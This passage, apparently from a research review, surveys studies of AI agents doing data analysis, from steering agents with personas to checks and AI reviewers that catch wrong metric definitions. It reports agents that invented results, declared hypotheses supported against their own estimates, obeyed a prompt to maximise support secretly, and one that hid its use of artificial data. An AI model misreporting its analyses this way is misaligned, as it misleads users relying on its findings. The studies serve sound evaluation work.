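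In the last stage, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its own report again. This had a much larger effect. Within the groups that converged on a measure, the interquartile range fell by 80% to 99%. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, the measure in the top-rated reports.

The volume results suggest that the agents were mostly copying. After reading the same five reports, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a convincing argument for one measure, most of the switches should have gone in one direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents agreed on whom to copy rather than on what was correct. Their study used simple prompts and one round of review, so a better-designed discussion might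 work better.

A user who saw only the final stage would see much closer agreement within each measure and might take it for a sign of quality. The earlier results show more accurately how much the question left open to interpretation.

### Steering agents with a prompt

An agent's analytic choices can also depend on what the prompt suggests the user wants. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the red-card data and a trial of whether AI tools speed up programmers. They fixed the estimand in advance, so the agents could not disagree about what to estimate, as the trading-volume agents did. They varied the persona, a passage in the prompt that tells the agent what attitude to take toward the hypothesis.

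An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run and scored it on 13 points, starting with whether the analysis targeted the agreed estimand. It then gave an overall verdict, passing 3,303 runs, or 67%. Reasons for failure included invented results, the wrong estimand and missing measures of uncertainty.

Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the one that pushed hardest for confirmation. The prompt for the latter was extreme, telling the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and not to mention this in the report. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

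The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive prompt and 23% of those with a neutral one. These rejections narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. In under 1% of runs, an agent reported support for a hypothesis although its own estimate pointed the other way. The auditor did not catch all of these, but a short program that compared the sign of each estimate with the prediction corrected them. The auditor rejected 18% of the runs by its own model, Claude, compared with 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder. Claude may have done better work, but the study does not rule out that the auditor was more lenient towards analyses like its own.

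*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used a gentler prompt. Each agent received a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then ran ten rounds of ten specifications and chose one of the 100 as its final result. The study covered four questions, with two opposing beliefs per question and 20 agents per belief, and produced 160 reports.

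Agents with opposite beliefs reached systematically different results on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. The two groups of agents had nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap grew as they explored different specifications and again when each picked a result to report. Specifying in advance which quantity to estimate did not remove the gap.

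One important choice was how to measure immigration. Analysts can use the stock (immigrants' share of the population) or the flow (the number of new arrivals). Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that had passed review. After adjustment for the other choices, using stocks cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using flows raised them about fivefold. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tried flows more often and stocks less often. Both measures fit the question "does immigration affect support for the welfare state?" An analyst has reason to prefer flows when estimating the effect of admitting more people next year, and stocks when comparing countries with long histories of immigration.

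An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 conflicting reports. Human experts reviewed 40 of them, three experts per report, and a majority found no major error in 78%. But the experts agreed only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They also judged a summary of the final specification, not the 99 others that the agent had left out. Their verdicts show that a reader of a normal paper would struggle to fault these analyses, but not that every definition in them was right.

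### The definition of "supported"

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* to test whether agents make research more uniform. They ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams from the Breznau study.

The agents used different methods. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. The researchers coded each statistical model by 174 possible decisions and measured the overlap between two models as the number of decisions they shared divided by the number that either used. The median overlap was 0.70 between Codex models and about 0.45 both between Claude Code models and between human ones, so Codex was much more uniform than the human teams and Claude Code was about as varied as they were. No agent's model was identical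 to any human team's.

Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy barely changed their average estimates. This seems to conflict with the results of Miao and colleagues, but the two studies used different designs and models. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, while Miao and colleagues had each agent search for ten rounds and pick one.

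A stronger prompt instructed the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Codex declared the hypothesis supported in 5 of 20 runs, up from 3.

The word "supported" needs a definition as much as "immigration" does. Some of Claude Code's ordinary plans included one, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Under the stronger prompt, 12 of the 20 plans had no criterion, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in a verdict of support. Without a rule in the plan, the agent can decide what "supported" means after seeing the results, and a reviewer has no standard to check the verdict against. A metric specification should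 therefore state what result would count against the hypothesis.

### Finding the forks in finished work

Reviewers can only judge the analytic decisions they know about. Bertran and colleagues recorded their agents' decisions using a fixed list of categories, but in one set of red-card analyses, a third of the 1,120 recorded items did not fit any category. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to find these decisions from the code.

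ForkSCOPE uses language models to split each script into decisions and link each decision to the sentences in the report that describe it. It then groups decisions that do the same thing into options, and rival options into forks. Two options are rivals if one competent analyst couldn't do both in the same script. For example, treating the middle category of skin tone as dark and treating it as light are rivals, so they belong to the same fork. Using logistic regression is compatible with dropping players with missing data, so those options belong to different forks.

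Balaji and colleagues applied it to 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of the red-card data. They found 317 forks with 777 options, but most forks came up in only a few analyses. They called a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and the analysts were truly divided. To measure division, they used the effective number of options,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … ),

where each p is the share of analyses that chose an option. An even split between two options gives 2. A split of 90% to 10% gives 1 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22, because nearly everyone agrees. Seventeen forks passed both tests, with a threshold of 1.5 for the effective number.

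The statistical choice of how to calculate the standard errors was most strongly associated with the final verdict. Definitions were also associated with it, including how to treat the middle category of skin tone and players with no rating. The agents did not make these choices at random, so the associations do not prove that any one choice changed the verdict.

Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report. In one comparison, this share roughly doubled when the researchers used a different model to do the reading. From the prose alone, ForkSCOPE recovered about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. Presumably many reports mention a choice without enough detail to reconstruct it. A reviewer who reads only the report will miss some decisions.

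The exact number of forks is also uncertain, since repeated runs on identical input gave between about 281 and 317. However, the 40 most common forks in one build, each reached by more than ten analyses, all appeared again in a second. ForkSCOPE can show a reviewer where to look, but a person has to decide which options are acceptable, and a common option in its map may still be a wrong definition.

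### Disagreement does not show which branch is right

When independent agents give different answers, the analysis usually contains a choice that somebody should examine. In the trading-volume results, for example, a user who had run only one agent would have had no hint that another reasonable measure reversed the answer. A handful of runs would probably have revealed it.

The majority's answer reflects the models' habits and contains no information about what the user wanted to know, so it can't settle which definition to use. Gao and Xiao's check with a second company's models shows that the majority depends on which company's model the user runs. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents measured volume in shares, and the median Claude estimate was a rise of 5.8% a year. Of 35 Codex agents that did the same task, 34 measured volume in shares, which gives a decline.

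The m-value, which Miao and colleagues propose as a companion to the p-value, has a similar limit. It measures how extreme a reported result is compared with other acceptable analyses of the same data. The analyst finds the share of analyses with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low, then doubles the smaller share. If 44 of 4,392 specifications (1%) are at least as low as the reported result, the m-value is 0.02. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, more than the 5% expected if researchers had reported typical results. This is useful evidence of selective reporting, and the pattern remained when Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison with Codex.

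But an unusual definition can be the right one. The only Codex agent that measured dollar volume found a rise of 5.8% a year. If no other Codex agent found a larger rise, its m-value among the 35 Codex agents is 2 × 1/35, or about 0.06, which looks suspicious. Among the 150 Claude agents, the same result would be close to the median and have an m-value of about 0.8 or more. Dollar volume is the correct measure for the pension fund in both cases.

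Disagreement can also come from mistakes. For example, a third of runs failed the audit by Bertran and colleagues. Before treating two answers as both defensible, a reviewer has to check each definition against the question's wording, any outside standard and the purpose of the analysis, because sometimes only one definition passes.

### Agreement among copies is weak evidence

Agreement between independent people is often good evidence, but agreement between copies of one model is weaker evidence because they share their training and therefore their habits. If a Codex agent measures shares 34 times out of 35, three runs will all do so about 92% of the time (0.971³), whether or not the user needs shares. The three clinical runs that excluded the same 184 eyes agreed in this way.

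Gao and Xiao found strong habits in how a single company's models chose measures. All the Opus agents measured market efficiency with variance ratios, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. All 150 agents estimated change by fitting a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have nudged the agents towards a trend. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's main statistical model by default included the stock and the flow of immigrants together, which none of the 342 human models did. Repeating the run would have made this choice look standard, although it was peculiar to one agent.

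Using models from different companies helps. Claude and Codex agents both found that the quoted spread had fallen by 6.2% a year, and they nearly agreed on volatility, at 3.1% and 2.9%. These concepts leave little room for choice, so the match is good evidence that the code works. On volume, running the second company's models revealed a strong preference that more runs of Codex would have confirmed.

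Alizadeh and colleagues found that two agents running on different companies' models got results that differed from the human teams' in the same direction when the outcome was a combined scale of support for social policy. The agents tended to build the scale from a more uniform set of survey items, while the human teams chose items for more varied theoretical reasons. If two agents agree on such a scale, both may still have left out part of what the person asking means by "support for social policy." A reviewer would have to read the list of items to find out.

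## Which automatic checks catch a wrong definition?

Automatic checks catch a wrong definition only if they include independent information about what the number should mean, such as a written formula or an answer someone worked out by hand. Checks that only compare the code with the data find many other errors but miss most wrong definitions. One data agent with such checks had a 70% lower rate of errors in combining and reshaping data than an earlier agent, but only an 11% lower rate of errors in choosing what to include.

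### A definition written in advance

A metric specification fixes the definition before anyone sees a result. For the question "How long do models stay on the leaderboard?", a full specification could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One model, identified by its listed name |
| Population | Every model at any rank in at least one snapshot |
| Period | The twelve monthly snapshots, months 1 to 12 |
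| Formula | Largest number of consecutive snapshots that include the model, averaged over models |
| Missing snapshot | Neither extends nor ends a run |
| Unfinished stays | Flag runs that include month 1 or month 12 as "at least this long" |
| Worked case | Listed in months 1, 2, 11 and 12: the answer is 2 |
| Excluded measure | Last month minus first month, plus one |

An agent with this specification no longer has to guess, and a program can compare the code with the formula and the worked case. But the specification may not suit the purpose of the person asking. For example, a manager may need the average length of a stay, and no program could discover that from the table.

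A pre-analysis plan does the same for a whole study by fixing the hypotheses, measures and statistical models before the analyst sees any results. Someone still has to check the code against the plan, since several runs in the clinical study of eye disease did not follow the plan supplied.

Experiments on AI models need an extra rule for failed outputs. The template in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) requires researchers to state which outputs count as valid and to write the outcome as a formula based on those outputs. If GPT-6 Astra had filled in such a template before its pilot for Epoch AI, it would have had to decide how to count runs that ended without an answer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls for the full prompts and the model version, which help other researchers repeat an experiment but don't define what it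 measures.

### Shared stores of definitions

A semantic layer is a shared store of approved metric formulas. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) gives the example of a broadband company, whose entry for active subscribers would state whether trial, pending and suspended accounts count. Some tools store these entries as code and record every change.

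The simplest semantic layer is a document in the model's prompt. When Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested one, about 30% of the answers were still wrong. Many of the wrong answers involved percentiles, correlations or rankings with a cut-off, which the document did not define.

*GROUND* adds a program that checks each query against the approved definitions before the query runs. For instance, a query for the number of repair orders must count distinct order numbers, because one order can fill several rows. If a query breaks a rule, the model receives a list of the violations and can revise the query up to three times.

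In the system's main test, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote queries for 100 questions about a fictional car retailer. Given only the schema, the model left out required filters on 78% of the questions and counted at the wrong level on 15%. Adding approved definitions to the prompt cut both error rates to zero without any checking. The full system then raised accuracy from 50% to 95%, but its checks triggered a revision on only 9 of 82 questions. Most of the gain probably came from extra information in the prompt, such as which dealers' data each user may see.

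On this benchmark, telling the model the definition helped more than enforcing it. Enforcement may matter more for longer queries, such as the company questions that Claude Code mostly got wrong even with expert notes.

GROUND also helps with metrics that nobody has defined, though it cannot guarantee that the model will refuse to calculate them. In a harder set of 40 questions, 16 asked for plausible metrics with no approved formula. Opus 4.8 used an invented or altered metric on 7.5% of the questions with GROUND, compared with an average of 55% in two simpler systems that lacked the approved definitions. But when asked for a year-over-year change, it still invented a growth formula in all three runs, and the program had no approved formula to compare it with.

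A stricter design stops the model from writing formulas. In the semantic layer sold by dbt Labs, the model picks a metric and a grouping by name, and a program generates the query. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, tested their company's product on 11 insurance questions, running each 20 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex correctly answered every question that the layer covered. The other three needed joins that the layer cannot express, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, and the models failed all of them. Such failures produce an error message instead of a plausible number.

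A language model then added three tables designed to make all 11 questions answerable. On these tables, accuracy through the layer was 98.2% for Sonnet and 100% for Codex, compared with 90.0% and 84.1% when the models wrote their own queries. These are strong results for questions that someone anticipated, but the layer still does not check whether the model picked the right metric. A leaderboard's layer with approved entries for both the span and the longest run would correctly compute whichever one the model chose.

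### Checks while the analysis runs

Most analyses don't have an approved formula for every step, but a check during the analysis can still compare each operation with what the agent has seen of the data. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends routine checks of this kind because it is hard to tell which earlier step caused a symptom that appears late.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first examined failures of DS-STAR, an earlier agent that already checks and revises its own plans. Of its 580 runs that scored zero on three benchmarks, 405 (69.8%) had returned a normal-looking wrong result with no warning. In one of these, the agent had to place two top-five lists side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, which paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced 25 rows instead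 of five.

Yan and colleagues then built RADAR, a system that runs an agent's operations and checks them along the way. For each file, it first makes a card that describes the contents and records whether the program inspected the whole file or only part. A language model uses the cards to select files for the question.

The agent then uses eight types of operation. For example, "Probe" lists the values in a column, "Query" runs SQL, and "Answer" submits the result. The agent must declare each operation's inputs and settings, and RADAR records these along with the operation's output.

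Before running a query, RADAR compares it with these records. If the query conflicts with the evidence, RADAR rejects it and returns the conflict, the evidence and hints for revising the query. If the evidence is incomplete, RADAR skips the check. If a query runs but returns no rows, RADAR returns a diagnosis instead of rejecting it, because an empty result can be correct.

Completeness has an exact definition for the check on text filters. Let L be the list of values that Probe returned for a column, d the number of distinct non-missing values in that column, and τ the largest number of values that Probe will list. The list is complete when

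0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d,

where |L| is the length of the list and |set(L)| is its length without duplicates. In other words, Probe has listed every value exactly once.

Suppose the complete list of values in a "country" column is "USA" and "Canada". A filter for "United States" cannot match any row, so RADAR rejects it and shows the agent the two values. If the agent had seen only the first 20 rows, RADAR would let the query run, because "United States" might appear further down.

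### What RADAR fixed and what it missed

Across 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors and DS-STAR made 405, with both agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RADAR failed to deliver a result on 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. RADAR also had a better way of finding and reading files, so its checks explain only part of the improvement. Turning off the checks, feedback and repairs raised RADAR's silent errors to 377. Turning off its initial exploration of file contents instead raised them to 409.

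The improvement varied greatly by type of error.

| Share of delivered results | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Any silent error | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| All other silent errors | 11.8% | 8.8% |

Transformation errors, such as the 25-row table, often leave evidence in row counts and column values, but scope and selection errors often don't. For example, a user may ask for sales by country, meaning the store's country, while the agent groups by the customer's country. Both columns exist and contain "USA", so nothing in the query conflicts with the data, and checking the records can't reveal which country the user meant.

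The scope figure therefore matters most for wrong definitions, since scope covers the choice of what to include in the analysis. Scope errors made up 42% of DS-STAR's silent errors and 56% of RADAR's. However, scope errors and wrong definitions only partly overlap. Some scope errors are oversights, and RADAR can help with those, as when its records showed that a join had dropped a whole year. Some wrong definitions would instead count as calculation errors, probably including the leaderboard span. RADAR would have no basis for rejecting the span, because the span's formula uses real columns and real months.

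### Testing the leaderboard result

Tests on the finished result can supply the missing information about meaning. The table shows several of these tests applied to code that computes the span when the specification asks for the longest run.

| Test | What happens | Span error exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Every value is between 1 and 12 | All values pass | No |
| Shuffling the rows leaves the result unchanged | Result unchanged | No |
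| No value exceeds the model's months present | B has 12 against 4, D has 9 against 5 | Yes |
| Hand-worked case: months 4 to 9 | Returns 6, as expected | No |
| Hand-worked case: months 1, 2, 11 and 12 | Returns 12 instead of 2 | Yes |
| Synthetic data with one unbroken stay per model | All values correct | No |
| Synthetic data with returns after an absence | Some values too high | Yes |
| Number of rows equals a published total of 27 | Totals match | No |
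| Recomputing with the longest run | Mean is 5.25 instead of 9.75 | Shows only that the choice matters |

Every test that exposes the error uses a model with a gap. Without a gap, the span and the longest run are equal, so no test on the output can distinguish them.

### Invariants

An invariant is a relation that must hold whatever the correct answer is. For every model, the longest run is at most the number of months present, which is at most the span. All three are equal if the model has no gaps and all differ if it has any, because a gap adds at least one unlisted month to the span and splits the listed months into at least two runs.

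The test in the table uses only the first part of this relation, so it would miss code that reports months present as the longest run. That code would give 4 for B, which does not exceed the 4 months present. A stricter test catches this error by requiring the longest run to be smaller than months present for any model with a gap.

The relation can also reveal missing data. If nobody collected month 6 and the code skips it, A has a longest run of 11 months and 11 months present, but a span of 12. The longest run equals the number of months present, so A never dropped off, and the longer span indicates the missing snapshot.

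Invariants can also describe how a result should respond to a change in the data. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes SQLHD, a system that uses it to find errors in AI-written database queries.

The best measurements of what such tests can catch come from operations research. Li and Hai (2026) tested LLM-generated mathematical models of planning problems in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. If the description of a problem calls a number a budget, raising that number should never make the best plan worse. A model is therefore faulty if the cost of its best plan rises from 3,540 to 3,890 when the budget rises from 200 to 401.

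The tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of planted error. They also caught 40.4% of the errors that left the final value unchanged, which a comparison with a gold answer would miss.

The tests caught all 270 missing constraints that met the conditions for the test when they used an independent description of the problem's constraints. They caught none when the description was derived from the AI-written model, because it lacked the same constraints as the model. An agent that derives its invariants from its own span code would miss its own omissions for the same reason.

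The description has to be correct as well as independent. On one benchmark, when a language model extracted the description from the text, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 models whose final values were correct. About a quarter of the flagged models had real faults, but most of the other flags came from extraction errors.

### Cases worked out by hand

A hand-worked case needs only a few rows of data and an answer worked out without the code. It is probably the easiest good test of a definition, because anyone who works out B's answer has to decide what counts as a stay. The cases should include awkward situations, such as a model that leaves and comes back, a missing month, and a model still listed at the end of the data.

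The expected answers should come before the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write tests for programs with subtle faults. Tests written before the code caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the model had produced the faulty code. The models tended to copy the program's mistakes into the expected answers. The study used programming exercises and mostly small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to data analysis. Even 25% is low, which is a reason to have a person supply some of the expected answers.

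In *Coding Triangle* (2025), when a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs of its tests, its programs scored up to 40% higher than on the real tests. When it wrote only the inputs and correct programs supplied the outputs, the difference was at most 5%. This suggests that an agent can propose unusual cases for the leaderboard, but someone who knows what "stay" should mean needs to work out the answers.

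### Synthetic data with a known answer

Analysts can also generate a larger dataset with a known answer and see whether the code recovers it. For the leaderboard, a program could create 1,000 models with stays and absences of known length.

*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes ARA, a system for studies of cause and effect that includes this test. AI agents first write and criticise a study protocol. ARA then generates one dataset in which the study's assumptions hold and up to three in which an assumption fails. The analysis code has to recover the planted effect and report the failed assumptions, and it can go through up to 12 rounds of revision.

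The researchers compared ARA with a single script from Claude Opus 4.6 on 33 studies, asking a precise and a vague question about each. ARA's estimates were closer to the published ones for the precise questions (an average error of 30%, compared with 39% for the script) but further away for the vague ones. ARA also failed to give a confidence interval in 24 of 66 cases, compared with 12 for the script. Some of these failures were crashes, but in others ARA reported that the data lacked something the study needed. Such a visible failure is better than a wrong estimate presented as sound, but ARA cost about $12 per study, compared with $0.15 for the script.

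ARA was worse than the single script at identifying the causal quantity (roughly, the estimand) that the original study had estimated. Its synthetic data could not fix this, because ARA generated them from its own protocol. If the protocol has the wrong estimand, so does the planted answer, and code that recovers that answer will pass. Similarly, someone who thinks of a stay as the time from first to last appearance would plant those durations, and the span code would pass. *AllotNet* (2026) compares writing the answer key first to preregistration. An answer key, like a preregistered plan, helps only if it contains the right definition.

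Analysts can make a deliberate change to real data instead of inventing a whole dataset. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) uses gene data in which the researchers deleted the gene in question or moved its activity to another cell type, so they know how a sound answer should change. One agent learned of a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file, so such tests must also remove clues to the change. In the leaderboard data, an analyst could delete B's listings in months 11 and 12. B's longest run should stay at 2, but the span code's answer would fall from 12 to 2.

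### Published totals and rival definitions

Comparing a total with a published figure is a quick way to test whether an analysis includes the right records. In the clinical study, comparing the number of eyes with the published figure would have exposed the boundary error. The test works less well for formulas. The leaderboard has 27 listings and the spans add up to 39, but the correct measure doesn't add up to 27 either, so checking the total confirms only that all the data loaded.

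Recomputing the result under an alternative definition is more useful when nobody has written a specification. The system in *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) writes a query for each reading of a request, runs them all and drops any reading that gives the same result as another. In the leaderboard example, all three definitions (span, months present and longest run) would remain because their results differ, and a user would see that the choice of definition changes the answer.

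But if the leaderboard listed only A and C, all three measures would average 9 months, and the system would treat them as equivalent. If C then returned in month 12 after a break, its span would be 9 months and its longest run 6.

A small invented database can reveal the difference earlier. One model listed only in months 1 and 3 is enough, since its span is 3 and its longest run is 1. *SpotIt* (2025) automatically searches for a database on which an AI-written query and the gold query return different results. In one case, it exposed a query that counted only patients diagnosed on 1 January 1997. *VeriPIE* (2026) uses the same idea to distinguish between two candidate queries, for example by adding a payment with no account number.

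These methods can compare only listed definitions. The assistant built by Liang and colleagues, for example, does not account for an interpretation missing from its list. Asking a model to write the analysis again is a poor way to find a missing interpretation. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), separately generated programs often share an underlying fault even when they fail on different inputs. Telling the second run to use a different definition is better.

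## How well do AI reviewers catch wrong definitions?

AI reviewers catch many wrong definitions when they can read the code and logs, but they may do no better than guessing when they see only the finished paper. In the most direct test, a reviewer that saw only the paper flagged 42% of the projects with a misused metric and 44% of those without one. When it also saw the code and logs, it flagged 76% of the projects with a misused metric and 29% of the others. Newer models find 70% to 80% of the errors that researchers plant in papers, but few of those errors concern what to measure.

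OpenAI trained models specifically to criticise summaries in 2022 and code in 2024. Most AI reviewers are now general-purpose models instructed to review a paper or an analysis, and some can also run code.

### With and without the code

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to paper. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data into training, misusing metrics, and choosing which experiment to report based on its score on the test data.

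For the metric test, Luo and colleagues invented a task in which a model must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. The instructions defined two equally good accuracy scores. One gave more weight to sequences with more varied shapes, and the other to those with more varied colours. The researchers then mislabelled some of the test data to lower one score and see whether the systems would report only the higher one.

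They found no sign of this, but the systems' choices were still arbitrary. Agent Laboratory used only the shape score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, but used both scores in 17 of the 20 runs where the colour score came first. The AI Scientist v2 clearly used a wrong definition in 16 of 40 runs, where it replaced both scores with others, such as its training loss, even though the instructions had specified what to measure.

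An AI reviewer based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, then judged 200 projects for each fault, 100 with the fault and 100 without it.

| Fault | Detected, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Detected, with code and logs | False alarms, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
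| Reporting by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The reviewer could barely tell faulty projects from sound ones when given only the paper. Sometimes the paper did not contain the necessary evidence. In one run, Agent Laboratory created an artificial dataset to save time and did not mention this in its paper.

Ordinary reviews may be harder than this test, because the prompt described the fault and how to look for it, whereas a reviewer usually doesn't know what to expect. Luo and colleagues also inserted the metric misuse into existing projects by hand, because it was rare in the real runs, and inserted faults may be easier to spot. But current models would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was a cheap, fast model even in 2025.

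*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found several analyses whose code ran without errors but computed the wrong quantity. In a disease outbreak model, a variable meant to count new infections counted recoveries instead. Recoveries lag infections, so the resulting curve could look normal but peak too late. In another analysis, the code used 365 observations a year for trading data, although a year has only about 252 trading days. Other reviewers with specialised instructions did not report these errors, but they criticised the statistical method in more detail.

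### Which errors do the benchmarks contain?

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 real errors in 83 published papers. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error.

But SPOT contains hardly any wrong definitions. Of the 91 errors, 82 are faulty equations or proofs, duplicated figures, or values that differ between the text, tables and figures. The other nine concern statistics, materials and experimental setup. Son and colleagues included only errors that the original authors had admitted and that a reader could find without outside data or code, which rules out most disputes about measurement.

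According to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), a single call to a newer model catches more than half of the 29 equation and proof errors in the SPOT benchmark's mathematics and computer science papers. AI finds these kinds of errors more easily than the others in SPOT. An earlier model, o3, found 62.6% of all the benchmark's equation and proof errors when given four attempts.

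Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. The best reviewer found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% of those in the machine learning papers. Reviewers did best on numerical errors, such as percentages that add up to more than 100, where the top score was 91% in both fields. They also did well on "general issues", such as a method that does not match the results. But that kind of error leaves two conflicting passages in the paper, which a wrong definition may not do. Zubeldia and colleagues left out questions such as whether the experiments were adequate, because these often have no clear right answer.

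Their results for citations are more relevant to definitions that come from outside the data. A reviewer often has to open a source to discover that a paper misreports it, just as it would have to look up a company's rule to know which transactions are "reportable". The researchers' own system, Skepthical, always retrieves the cited papers, and it found 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers. No other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have retrieved the papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models seem more familiar with the literature, compulsory retrieval made no clear difference. If an analysis depends on an unfamiliar rule, requiring the reviewer to look it up is therefore safer than merely allowing the reviewer to do so.

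Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors, including errors of construct validity, in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven systems, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. These totals also include statistical errors and unsupported causal claims, so they don't measure how well the systems catch wrong definitions.

All seven errors that every system missed were made by deleting information from a paper. In one case, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system asked whether there were other measures. This suggests that AI reviewers may also miss a wrong definition when the agent that chose it doesn't report the choice.

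*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested whether AI models could find 24 faults that experts had corrected in a benchmark's tasks. The best model found 13, and five models together found 20. The audits could reveal conflicts between a task's instructions and its answer program, such as a program that removed some genes although the instructions didn't mention this. For three of the other four faults, which depended on conventions in the field, the models identified the right area but not the exact problem. All five models entirely missed the last fault, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio". One example is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that reviewers find contradictions more easily than missing or vague definitions.

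An AI reviewer can also detect an error without reporting it. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026), which runs on a small model, reported 27% of the errors planted in findings, results and conclusions. Some of the errors it didn't report appeared in its review log.

### How many complaints are false?

For most of the reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of comments on papers without planted errors were clearly wrong. That figure doesn't measure how many sound papers get flagged. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and only three were clearly false. But that is about seven comments per paper, so a user who sent back every paper with a comment would still send back nearly all of them.

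The prompt affects both the detection rate and the share of false comments. In astrophysics, detailed instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate from 29% to 61%, and the agent began writing scripts to check numbers. With a short prompt that only named the kinds of error to look for, it detected 53% of errors, but the share of false comments rose from 7% to 17%. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models with an aggressive prompt rejected about 64% of the research proposals that human reviewers had considered sound, although the models may have found some flaws that the reviewers missed.

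False positives also bother users. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collected votes on the comments of a public review tool. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, and most of the users' complaints were about false positives and nitpicks. In *PRISM* (2026), at least 3.6% of the flaws raised by the most sensitive AI reviewer were invalid, compared with at least 16.2% for another system.

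### Judging definitions before seeing results

After AI peer review failed to bring their 150 trading agents closer together, Gao and Xiao designed a stricter process in which no agent checks its own work. It begins with a published paper's data and code. One agent records the paper's main claim, and another recomputes the published estimate. Four more agents then do the central work:

1. One agent lists the forks, such as how to define the outcome and which records to include. It proposed between 138 and 266 options per paper.
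2. Another agent judges whether each option is theoretically justified, statistically valid and different from the others. It also chooses the significance test. It does this before any agent has run the alternatives.
3. An implementation agent writes a program that runs the approved combinations.
4. A reviewing agent compares the program with the approved list and the raw data. It can block the results until the implementation agent has fixed every serious problem.

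The order matters because a reviewer who knows the result may judge the definition by whether the number seems plausible or welcome. In the leaderboard example, the reviewer would have to decide whether a "stay" can include gaps without knowing that the choice changes the average from 5.25 months to 9.75.

Judging a definition before seeing the result does not correct a misreading of the question. It also keeps the reviewer from seeing an absurd result that could expose a wrong definition, such as tool calls that seemed to last 25 days. A reviewer can keep the benefit of judging blind and still use this evidence by checking the result afterwards. The agents in this process are only partly blind, because they know the published result but not which alternatives would overturn it.

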